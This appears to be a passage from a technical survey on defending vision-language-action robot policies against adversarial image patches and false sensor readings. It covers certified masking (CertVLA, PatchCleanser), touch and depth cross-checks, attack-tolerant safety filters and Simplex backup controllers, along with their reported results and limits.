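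Under one patch attack, RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's average success rate from zero to 52.9%. Wang and colleagues' defence averaged 64% against the same type of attack, with nearly the same success rate without an attack, but the two teams used different patches and positions. RECLAIM helped a second policy, NORA, much less, raising its success rate from 37.1% to 40.1%.

Turning off RECLAIM's discount for the arm lowered success by only 2.5 percentage points, from 52.9% to 50.4%. Other checks based on the arm's position stayed on, so the test somewhat understates the value of geometry. Still, most of RECLAIM's benefit seems to come from comparing edits and keeping the good ones. RECLAIM does not compare two estimates of the arm's position, so it provides less redundancy than the joint check.

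The defence also has drawbacks that the averages don't show. In the Long suite, it lowered the success rate from 50% to 30% without an attack, and by 25 percentage points with a harmless grey patch. A decision takes 0.55 seconds on average, about twice as long as without the defence, but each full search takes almost six seconds, during which a robot would have to wait or continue with an older decision. The tests did not include an adaptive attacker.

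### Touch, force and depth

Joint sensors cannot show whether the gripper is holding something, but touch and force sensors can. In the ReViP experiment, π0 continued the task without the cup because its gripper was closed. A pressure sensor on the fingers would have revealed that they held nothing, if some component had checked its readings.

In *MAIA*, Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much force readings help predict trouble such as jamming or lost contact. Their model predicts the images and forces that planned movements should produce, and a second network estimates whether something will go wrong. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of normal cases and the share of abnormal cases classified correctly. On familiar tasks, adding force readings to images and planned movements raised it from 0.665 to 0.765. The gain was largest for wiping, from 0.604 to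 0.743, because an image may not show whether a cloth is pressing on the table.

On a real arm, π0.5 generated eight possible movements at a time and MAIA selected the one least likely to cause a problem. The success rate across 18 tasks rose from 52.6% to 61.5%. The trials involved ordinary errors rather than attacks. MAIA combines images and force readings in learned networks, so a false image could also corrupt its warnings.

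A detector that receives no images avoids this problem. *CoTacWAM* (2026) describes one that is trained separately from the policy and uses only touch readings and the recent movement of the joints and gripper. The detector reports a failure only when its score stays high for some time, because a brief rise in force may just mean that a plug has reached the end of its socket. A patch cannot directly change the detector's inputs, but the detector can catch a mistake only after the robot has touched something.

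*Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026) also checks vision and touch separately, scoring possible actions by both. *Detect, Reject, Correct* (Lee, Tan and colleagues, 2020) presents an earlier method that identifies a corrupted sensor, discards its data and fills the gap from the other sensors. It coped with types of corruption absent from its training, but it detects corruption by measuring how well a network can reconstruct each sensor's own data, so a false reading that looks normal could pass.

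Touch sensors can also be attacked. *PhantomTac* (2026) presents a physical attack on magnetic touch sensors, and *GhostTac* (2026) describes attacks that disrupt grip control, slip detection and material recognition without touching the sensor. A designer who uses touch to check the camera therefore has to justify trusting the touch sensors, just as with the joint readings.

Depth sensors could help with objects that joint sensors miss, such as a bowl, because they measure how far away those objects are. *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (2026) describes a check of this kind outside robotics, in a system called Scoop. Scoop compares the depth that a network infers from an image with the depth a sensor measures, to detect when someone is showing the camera a picture of a scene instead of the scene itself. The paper warns that attackers can now generate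 plausible depth data from ordinary photographs, so agreement proves little if they can replace both inputs, which someone with only a printed patch cannot do.

A robot gains this protection only if it compares the two measurements before combining them. The policies in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) instead merge depth with colour features before computing a movement. Like the camera and LiDAR networks in cars, they have no separate check that would use a correct depth reading to reject a false image.

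## Certified protection by masking parts of the image

Even a single camera image has some redundancy, because a patch covers only a small part of it and the rest still shows the scene correctly. Masking defences hide different parts of the image in turn and look for a result that doesn't depend on any one part. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea for a certified defence of VLA policies. Its proof covers any patch up to a chosen size, whatever is printed on it, whereas the joint-sensor check of Wang and colleagues has no such proof.

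### Masks that cover every possible patch

CertVLA takes its masks from a defence for networks that label images, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal presented in *PatchCleanser* (2021). The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the defence uses a set of blank squares at fixed positions. Wherever the patch lies, at least one square must hide all of it. Trying a mask at every pixel would take tens of thousands of model runs, so neighbouring masks are several pixels apart. They also have to be larger than the patch, or it could fall between two of them. The rule is:

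P ≤ M − s + 1

P is the width of the largest patch, M is the width of a mask and s is the step from one mask to the next, all in pixels. For example, masks 75 pixels wide, placed every 38 pixels, hide any patch up to 75 − 38 + 1 = 38 pixels wide. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 74 and the second covers pixels 38 to 112. A 38-pixel patch that extends past pixel 74 starts at pixel 38 or later, where the second mask begins. An image 224 pixels wide needs five mask positions in each direction, for a total of 25 masks.

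A grid of 8 by 8 masks covers the same patches with squares only 61 pixels wide. Each mask then hides less of the scene, but the policy has to process more masked images.

### Why the result must survive two masks

PatchCleanser first labels the image once with each mask applied. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Under attack, the label should be correct when the mask hides the patch, but may be wrong with the other masks. A majority vote would fail because the patch stays at least partly visible under most masks.

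PatchCleanser therefore checks each label that differs from the majority by keeping the mask that produced it and adding each mask in the set in turn as a second mask. If all the resulting labels agree, it returns that label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

If the network labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, PatchCleanser returns the correct label whatever the patch shows. A wrong label can't pass the test, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes because the mask that produced it already hides the patch.

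To certify an image against one patch, Xiang and colleagues require its label to stay the same when two masks are applied. For K patches, they require 2K masks, which makes several small patches harder to tolerate than one large one. In a test on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a set with 1,000 categories, they certified 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the image, but only 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. Secure state estimation has a similar requirement, since tolerating s false sensors means the state must still be recoverable after the loss of any 2s sensors.

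A developer can check the two-mask condition in advance by trying every pair of masks on labelled test images. On the full ImageNet test set, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. The condition held for 62.1% of the images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, so no attacker restricted to such a patch can push accuracy on that test set below that level.

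### From labels to movements

CertVLA requires robot movements only to be close, because they almost never match exactly, as labels can. For each mask i, the policy computes a movement Aᵢ from the masked image. CertVLA then adds each mask j in turn, and the policy computes a movement Aᵢⱼ from the image with both masks. CertVLA accepts Aᵢ only if every Aᵢⱼ is close to it.

Suppose a policy moves a gripper only sideways, and three masks together cover every possible patch position. Two movements count as close if they differ by at most 0.3 cm. A patch lies under mask 3. The table shows the movements in centimetres.

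| First mask | Alone | With mask 1 | With mask 2 | With mask 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 1.1 | Rejected |
| Mask 2 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.9 | Rejected |
| Mask 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Accepted |

With mask 1 or 2 alone, the patch stays visible, and adding mask 3 changes the movement by about 3 cm. With mask 3 in place, adding another mask barely changes the movement, so the robot moves 1.0 cm. The second mask is only a check, and the robot uses the movement computed from the image with one mask.

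CertVLA may also accept a movement computed with the patch in view. In that case, hiding the patch changed the movement by no more than the tolerance, so the patch had little influence on it.

To save time, the program drops a first mask as soon as it fails one check, and stops searching once one passes every check. If none passes, the robot uses the movement with the smallest disagreement found, and CertVLA marks the decision as uncertified.

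### How close is close enough

A movement consists of several numbers for each time step. For each number, CertVLA divides the difference between the two predictions by the largest difference the range allows. If a number can range from −1 to 1 and the single-mask prediction is 0.2, the largest possible difference is 1.2, so a change to 0.5 counts as 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. The distance d is the average of these ratios over all the numbers in the steps the robot will run.

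Because d is an average, a large change in one number can pass if the others barely change. When an action has seven numbers, switching the gripper from fully open to fully closed at every step adds only 1/7, or about 0.14, to d.

Some masks also change the movement more than others even without an attack, for instance because they hide the bowl instead of a corner of the table. Lu and colleagues therefore record d for every pair of masks in a set of clean runs. They then divide each pair's distance by Qᵢⱼ, the 95th percentile of that pair's distances in the clean runs: zᵢⱼ = d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ)/Qᵢⱼ.

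They then use a second set of clean runs to find a threshold τ that applies to all pairs. Each run gets a score:

S = max over decisions ( min over first masks ( max over second masks zᵢⱼ ) )

Each calibration run's score is the lowest threshold at which every decision in the run would have passed. The designer chooses α, the share of clean runs that the test may reject. With n calibration runs, the threshold τ is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If future clean runs are statistically like the calibration runs, each passes with a probability of at least 1 − α.

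Lu and colleagues set α to 0.5. With 19 calibration runs, τ would be the median score, the tenth smallest. At this α, the test can reject up to half of all clean runs. With a lower α, it would reject fewer, but τ would rise and accepted movements could differ more from the attack-free ones.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem states that every accepted movement is close to one the policy would have computed with the patch masked. One of the second masks hides the whole patch, so the masked image is the same as it would be without an attack. Before accepting the movement, CertVLA checked that it differed from the prediction for this image by at most τ times the unit for that pair of masks. The proof assumes nothing about the patch except its size, so it holds against an attacker who knows the defence.

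The second theorem extends this to a whole run. If every decision passes, every movement the robot makes is close to an attack-free prediction for the situation it is in, even if the patch moves between decisions. COMMIT and MMCert certify only single predictions. CertVLA can certify a run only as it happens, so a designer doesn't know beforehand which runs will qualify.

Neither theorem guarantees that the robot completes its task. That guarantee requires a further condition, that a run succeeds whenever all its movements stay this close to attack-free predictions made under two masks. PatchCleanser's condition involves a limited number of masked images, which a computer can check one by one, but the condition for robots covers countless sequences of slightly different movements, each leading to different images. Lu and colleagues support it by testing the policies under random masks, which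 is weaker than a proof.

A policy that ignored its camera images would pass every check, because no mask would change its movements. Policies may have partly memorised the tasks in LIBERO, so some of the agreement between movements across masked images there may come from memory rather than from what remains visible.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Lu and colleagues tested four policies in LIBERO against printed patches and against misleading textures on objects. The table shows the average over the four suites. A run counts as certified only if it succeeded and every decision passed.

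| Policy | Patches: succeeded | Patches: certified | Textures: succeeded | Textures: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained | 94% | 82.5% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94% | 94% | 78% | 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.75% | 84% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

Under patch attack, every decision in OpenVLA-OFT's successful runs was certified. About a quarter of π0's successful runs contained at least one uncertified decision, and in the Spatial suite it succeeded in 82% of runs, but only 36% of all runs were certified. Some success rates were also below average, with OpenVLA-OFT succeeding in only 40% of runs under texture attacks in the Long suite.

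The main results don't include the same policies without the defence, so the comparison has to come from other studies. Zhu and colleagues' tests of RECLAIM included patches from the same two attack papers. With these patches, OpenVLA without a defence succeeded in 0–9% of runs, depending on the attack, and RECLAIM raised this to 38–55%. CertVLA's 94% is much higher, but Lu and colleagues had retrained OpenVLA on images with two masks. Ordinary OpenVLA succeeds in only 76.5% of runs without an attack, so part of the 94% must come from the retraining.

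The certified rates, including the 94%, count runs certified under the attacks that Lu and colleagues tried, whereas PatchCleanser's 62.1% is a lower bound for every attack within the stated size. Another patch of the same size could make more decisions fail the test, and the theorems don't limit how often this happens.

The high rates are also hard to reconcile with the calibration. With α at 0.5, a new clean run should have only slightly more than a 50% chance of passing if no two calibration runs have the same score, but OpenVLA-OFT passed in at least 94% of runs under patch attack. Its test runs may have been more consistent than the calibration runs, or the calibration runs may have been too few to set the threshold precisely.

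On a real arm, π0.5 had to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, with ten trials per condition. It succeeded in 90% of trials without a patch, 40% with a patch, and 60% with both the patch and the defence. Only 30% were certified. With the defence, the robot succeeded in two more trials. If the defence had no effect and the robot succeeded half the time, a gain at least that large would occur in about one in four such experiments.

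Uncertified decisions can do lasting harm. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a digital patch to disturb OpenVLA-OFT in the Long suite, then removed it after five action chunks, or two seconds of movement. The robot could still complete the task in only 36.2% of runs, compared with 89.9% when they instead added errors of the same size in random directions. CertVLA compares each movement with the attack-free prediction for the robot's current state, so if an uncertified movement has put the arm in a bad position, later decisions may pass the test and the task may still fail.

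### An attack budget measured in area

Interval fusion compares separate sensors and assumes a limit on how many may give false readings. CertVLA instead compares partial views of the same scene and assumes a limit on how much of the image the attack covers. The patch can corrupt most of these views, far more than voting among sensors can tolerate. The defence still works because the patch is confined to one place, so the designer knows that at least one view excludes it. This resembles the search in secure state estimation, which sets some sensors aside and checks whether the rest are consistent with each other.

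The guarantee covers one connected region per camera image, which must fit in a square of P by P pixels. A 38-pixel square is about 3% of an image 224 pixels wide. Wu and colleagues tested patches 50 pixels wide, which would need a larger P. The patterned tablecloth from *RefCloth* filled far more of both cameras' images than such a square. Blinding a camera or blurring its whole image exceeds any such limit. The theorems also assume that the joint readings are correct.

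When Lu and colleagues increased P to allow for larger patches, both the success rate and the certified rate fell because the policy needed more or larger masks. Two 75-pixel masks blank out up to 22% of the image. If they hide the only view of the bowl, the remaining pixels can't show where it is.

A patch also looks larger as a camera approaches it. If it is 30 pixels wide from 40 cm away, it is about 60 pixels wide from 20 cm. A designer therefore has to choose P for the closest view, which for a wrist camera comes just before the grasp.

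Two cameras make masking harder because the same patch usually appears in a different part of each image, and one choice of masks has to hide it in both. If each image needs 25 mask positions, covering every combination takes 625 pairs. The paper defines its covering set for a single region, so a designer with two cameras has to make sure the masks cover these pairs too.

### Thousands of model runs per decision

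With 64 masks and no early stopping, CertVLA runs the policy 64 times with one mask and 64 × 64 = 4,096 times with two, for a total of 4,160 runs. In *TurboVLA*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured 219 milliseconds per run for π0 on one RTX 4090 graphics card. At that speed, a single decision would take about 15 minutes. Black and colleagues report 73 milliseconds for π0 on the same type of card, and at that speed a decision would still take five minutes.

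Early stopping saves a lot of time when the first mask passes, but the policy still has to process the image with all 64 second masks. That takes about 14 seconds at the slower speed and five at the faster one, whereas π0 normally processes a new image within a second. A simulator can pause until the next decision, but objects on a real table may move in the meantime.

Using fewer masks, several graphics cards or a faster policy would reduce the delay. With 25 masks, the maximum falls to 650 runs. TurboVLA, a small policy developed by Xie and colleagues, takes 31 milliseconds per run and succeeds in 97.6% of LIBERO trials without an attack. With 64 masks, it would need about two seconds for a decision if the first mask passed, and just over two minutes in the worst case. Lu and colleagues did not test TurboVLA, so its performance on masked images is unknown.

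*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second round of masking for image labels. It arranges the masks so that each possible patch is hidden by several of them, and the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. The paper reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. It proves how many masks hide each patch, but not that its rule for choosing among the labels always picks the right one. The rule also counts how many masks give exactly the same label, so a version for robots would need a way to decide when different movements count as the same.

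## Safety filters and backup controllers that allow for false readings

CertVLA needs thousands of model runs because its proof covers what the policy computes. Another approach needs less computation because it checks only the movements the policy proposes, without proving anything about the policy itself. A small program, simple enough to verify, sits between the policy and the motors and changes any movement that could lead to an unsafe state. This program relies on the positions of the robot and nearby objects, so false readings can cause it to make errors too. Some designs account for false readings, but those built so far for VLA robots generally do not.

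### How a safety filter works

A safety filter uses a function h(x) that is zero or positive when the state x is safe and negative when x is unsafe. If an arm must stay at least 5 cm from a wall, h can be the arm's distance from the wall minus 5 cm. At a distance of 12 cm, h is 7 cm, which is the arm's safety margin.

The function is a control barrier function if there is always a command that keeps the margin from shrinking too quickly:

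h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ)h(xₜ)

The designer chooses γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the arm may use half of its remaining margin at each step, so it can advance 3.5 cm, then 1.75 cm, and so on, without crossing the limit. With γ close to 1, it may use almost the whole margin in one step. If the arm starts too close to the wall, the condition makes it back away.

At each step, the filter looks for the command that satisfies this condition and differs least from the policy's command. A safe command passes unchanged. The guarantee holds for any policy, because the proof uses only h and how the robot responds to commands. But the filter calculates h from an estimate of the state. If a sensor falsely reports 12 cm when the arm is 8 cm from the wall, an advance of 7 cm appears safe but leaves the arm 1 cm from the wall.

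### Acting safely in every plausible state

If a system is 2s-sparse observable, an estimator can recover the true state despite s false sensors, and an ordinary safety filter is enough. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, study systems that do not meet this condition. They call a state plausible if it fits the readings of all but at most s sensors, and they allow only commands that satisfy the barrier condition for every plausible state. The true state is always plausible, so the robot stays safe even if nobody can tell which sensors are false.

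Suppose the arm has two distance sensors that report 8 and 12 cm, and at most one reading is false. The margin is 3 cm by the first reading and 7 cm by the second. With γ close to 1, the arm may advance only 3 cm. If the true distance was 12 cm, the arm stops 9 cm from the wall and can't press a button that it can reach only from 6 cm. The attacker can no longer cause a collision but can still keep the robot from doing its job.

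The filter has only finitely many plausible states to check if the system is s-sparse observable. Otherwise, some attacks leave infinitely many plausible states, and no detector can always distinguish an attack from normal operation.

Even with only two plausible states, a safe command may not exist. For example, a drone between two walls might be flying fast towards the left wall in one plausible state and towards the right wall in the other. Any command that brakes the drone in one state would speed it up towards the wall in the other.

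Tan and colleagues show how to choose safety limits that avoid this problem. If at most s of the n sensors give false readings, and s is less than half of n, a plausible state can differ from the true one only in ways that some group of n − 2s sensors cannot detect. If the safety limit doesn't depend on those differences, every plausible state has the same safety margin, so a command that is safe for one is safe for all.

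One example is a vehicle on a flat surface with eight sensors, two for position and two for speed in each of two directions. One false sensor can make the vehicle's position uncertain, but not its speed, because changes in position also reveal speed. The designer can therefore guarantee before the vehicle starts that it will stay within a speed limit. The theorem does not guarantee in advance that the vehicle will stay inside a given area.

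The filter can still keep a moving vehicle inside the safe area as long as it finds a command that is safe in every plausible state. In a simulation, three of the eight sensors gave false readings that were consistent with each other, which left four plausible states. The filter kept all four inside a square, so the real vehicle stayed inside too.

### Faster computation and nonlinear systems

Listing the plausible states takes a long time when there are many groups of sensors to test. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* presents a method that calculates a cautious limit on the command without the list.

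The method splits the system's motion into basic patterns and treats each one separately. If nine sensors respond to a pattern and at most five sensors give false readings, at least four of the nine are correct, so the method can discard any value for that pattern supported by fewer than four sensors. It then takes the most dangerous remaining value for each pattern and adds these values up. With ten patterns and two possible values for each, it compares 20 values instead of 1,024 combinations.

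The fast method is more cautious than the exact one. Suppose one pattern brings the arm either 2 or 5 cm closer to a wall and another brings it 1 or 4 cm closer, but 5 and 4 together would require more than s false sensors. The worst plausible case is 6 cm, but the fast method allows for 9 cm. In a simulation with five false sensors out of 11, the system left the safe region when it had no filter. Both the exact and the fast filter kept it inside, and the fast one kept it further from the edge.

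*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* extends the filter to nonlinear systems. With an exact model, the filter keeps the robot safe under s-sparse observability as long as a safe command exists at every step. Under 2s-sparse observability, only the true state is plausible, so a safe command always exists. If the model is slightly inaccurate, each plausible state becomes a small region, the filter needs a larger margin, and the proof must again assume that a safe command exists.

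The paper tests this in a simulation of a wheeled vehicle with five sensors, two of which give false readings. The vehicle stayed inside its assigned strip with the filter but left it without the filter. Any three sensors are enough to determine the vehicle's state, except when it stands still or moves only along one axis. A designer would have to check for similar exceptions in a robot arm, which often pauses.

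### Flight tests

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, adapted the method to noisy sensors and tested it on a quadrotor drone. They assume the noise stays within a known limit, so each plausible state becomes a small region, and the filter allows for the worst point in that region. In the wall example, if the 8 cm estimate could be off by 0.5 cm, the arm could advance only 2.5 cm.

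A drone's dynamics are nonlinear, but its flight controller already handles tilt and motor speeds. The team therefore modelled only how the drone's horizontal speed follows the commanded speed, which is close to linear. A similar simplification may work for robot arms whose motors follow speed commands accurately.

The drone had to follow a path inside a square six metres wide. The filter received two sets of position and speed readings and could tolerate one false reading. The team tested four kinds of false position data. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square in three of the four tests. With the secure filter, it returned to the square and stayed there. In one test it kept an unnecessarily large distance from one side, the same loss of performance as in the wall example.

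These flights provide limited evidence. The second set of readings was a software copy of the first, so the filter was never tested on two real sensors that disagree slightly. The team also inserted the false data in software and left physical attacks on the sensors to future work. When no command was safe in every plausible state, the drone received a command to stop moving. Stopping is sensible in an empty square, but the theorem does not cover it.

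The theory behind these filters also shares secure state estimation's assumption that the same sensors stay false throughout.

### Backup controllers

A safety filter adjusts individual commands, while the Simplex design switches to another controller when danger is near. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a capable but unverified controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally developed the design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running.

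*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the capable one. For a fixed arm, it might only brake and hold its position, which makes it much easier to verify than a VLA policy. A humanoid robot needs a more elaborate backup because it may fall over if it simply stops.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller early enough for the arm to stop at a safe distance. Suppose an arm moves towards a wall at 50 cm per second, the switch takes 0.1 seconds, and the brakes slow the arm by 250 cm per second every second. The arm travels 5 cm before it starts to brake and another 5 cm while braking. To keep the arm at least 5 cm from the wall, the monitor must switch when the arm is 15 cm away. If a sensor reports 15 cm when the true distance is 11 cm, the arm stops only 1 cm from the wall,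 even though the backup controller worked perfectly.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves, for learned control of mobile phone networks, that such a switch needs sensors redundant enough to determine the safety-relevant quantity, but not necessarily the whole state.

Common-cause failures are therefore a danger here too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that copies of a learned component can share its design faults, which is a reason to use a different method for the backup. But a different method helps little if it uses the same false data. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) states that a safety case for a Simplex system must examine the sensors, power supply and processors that its parts share.

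*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) places a Simplex switch around a driving VLA in a simulator. The simulator gives the backup controller a detailed map and the true positions of all other road users, which no real car has. So the experiment can show how switching affects driving, but not whether the backup would withstand an attack on its sensors.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the design to obstacle detection in self-driving cars. The car keeps its learned detector and adds a separate one, which engineers can check, to catch obstacles the learned one misses. This could help against objects such as Cao and colleagues' traffic cone, which the LiDAR recorded but the network processing its data missed. A simpler program that treats any solid surface in the car's path as an obstacle would have had the data it needed to detect the cone.

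Simplicity alone does not protect a system. Zhu and colleagues defeated radar software that did not use a neural network. A separate detector also can't help if the raw readings don't show the obstacle.

### Safety filters for VLA robots

Developers have begun to add safety filters to VLA robots, mainly to keep the arm from hitting objects unrelated to its task. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called AEGIS. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, a detector finds it in the image, and depth readings give its position. AEGIS then encloses this object in one ellipsoid and the gripper in another, and a control barrier function keeps the two apart.

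Three filters from 2026 go further:

- Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, use the policy's own attention to identify the object it is reaching for. They treat all other objects as obstacles and update their positions at every step.
- Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, protects the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper, and tracks a moving obstacle.
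- Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and anything it holds. They map the occupied space with depth sensors and calculate a function that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space.

All four teams tested their filters with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO to which Hu and colleagues added obstacles. The table shows the share of runs without a collision when the obstacles stood still. The studies used different set-ups and definitions of a collision, so small differences between filters mean little.

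| Filter | What it protects | π0.5 alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Gripper | 17% | 69% |
| Park and colleagues | Gripper | 18% | 73% |
| Agarwal | Gripper, wrist and forearm | 17% | 73% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Whole arm and held object | 23% | 91% |

These are large improvements, but all four filters depend on accurate perception. Hu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the ellipsoids enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the perception system never underestimates an obstacle's size. Agarwal's proof assumes an exact state, exact shapes and an obstacle that doesn't move, so the paper treats the drop in collisions as an experimental result. Park and colleagues' filter keeps the gripper away from ellipsoids that it calculates from segmented images and depth readings, so an error in either can misplace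 an ellipsoid.

Perception errors cause failures even without an attacker. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to AEGIS picking the wrong obstacle, misjudging its position or underestimating its size. In 6 of 624 runs, Agarwal's filter guarded the wrong object because the vision-language model had named it incorrectly.

Better perception would not prevent every collision. In one of Agarwal's tests with a moving obstacle, the robot collided in 46% of runs without the filter and 22% with it. When the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and motion from the simulator, the rate was still 18%. The filter only approximates how the arm's segments move and leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected.

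The filters also react differently when they find no safe command. Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm, whereas Agarwal's runs the policy's original command. Running that command is the worse choice under attack, because the attack may have made it dangerous.

A filter gives less protection if it shares a weakness with the policy. Park and colleagues' method reads the policy's attention in only 0.8 milliseconds, but a false image that disturbs the policy may also disturb that attention. AEGIS uses separate models, though they still have to recognise the obstacle in a colour image. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter relies on measured depth, so a flat printed patch should affect it less, provided the sensor doesn't calculate depth from ordinary images.

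The method of Tan, Ames et al. suggests how to make such filters tolerate false readings. Hu et al. and Park et al. merge depth data from several views into one set of points, so false points from one view can distort the filter's only estimate of where obstacles are. A designer could instead keep the estimates separate and require each movement to be safe under every plausible estimate. Interval fusion would also work, under its usual conditions. If three sensors give a fused range of 8 to 12 cm for the distance to an obstacle, the filter would use 8 cm, the shortest distance in that range.

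Such a filter would make the arm more cautious, and existing filters already cause some tasks to fail. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of runs that avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when the filter protected the gripper, wrist and forearm. Hu and colleagues observed that a filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, and that the policy may behave erratically there. Even so, AEGIS raised the average success rate from 58% to 68%, because collisions often ruin a task.

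### Before, beside or after the policy

A designer can use redundant sensors in three places. Fusing their readings before the policy gives the policy a more reliable estimate. A check running alongside the policy, such as the comparison with the joint sensors, raises an alarm when readings conflict. A filter or backup controller after the policy limits what the robot can do.

| Place | What it can guarantee | What it cannot guarantee |
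|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | The fused estimate stays within a known error | The policy responds correctly to the estimate |
| Beside the policy | An alarm, if an honest sensor measures the same quantity and the conflict is larger than normal errors | A correct value with which to continue the task |
| After the policy | The robot stays within set limits on joint angles, speed or distance | The robot completes its task |

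Each of these guarantees also requires that the number of sensors giving false readings stay within the attack budget. A guarantee enforced on the policy's output also requires that a safe command always exist.

A filter needs only the joint sensors to enforce the last row's limits on joint angles, speed, and distance to a wall or table whose position was measured during installation. A printed patch can't change the joint readings, so the filter can enforce these limits even if every camera image is false. Protecting people and movable objects is harder because the filter needs cameras, depth sensors or similar devices to find them.

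No filter of this kind can make the robot pick up the right object. If a patch causes a policy to pick up a bottle of cleaning fluid instead of a bottle of water, the movement may stay within every limit on distance and speed. To prevent the mistake, the filter would have to recognise the bottles, which the policy failed to do.

Collision limits can't avoid this problem entirely. A gripper has to touch its target, so something must determine which object the arm may approach. Park and colleagues' method excludes an object from the list of obstacles only when the policy's attention clearly favours it. Otherwise, it treats everything in the scene as an obstacle, which is safe but prevents the arm from grasping anything.

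The three places can work together, for example when a check beside the policy triggers a backup controller. If a robot has only one depth sensor to spare, connecting it to the filter protects against collisions more reliably than adding it to the policy's inputs, because the filter applies a fixed rule to its readings, whereas the policy may have learned to ignore them.
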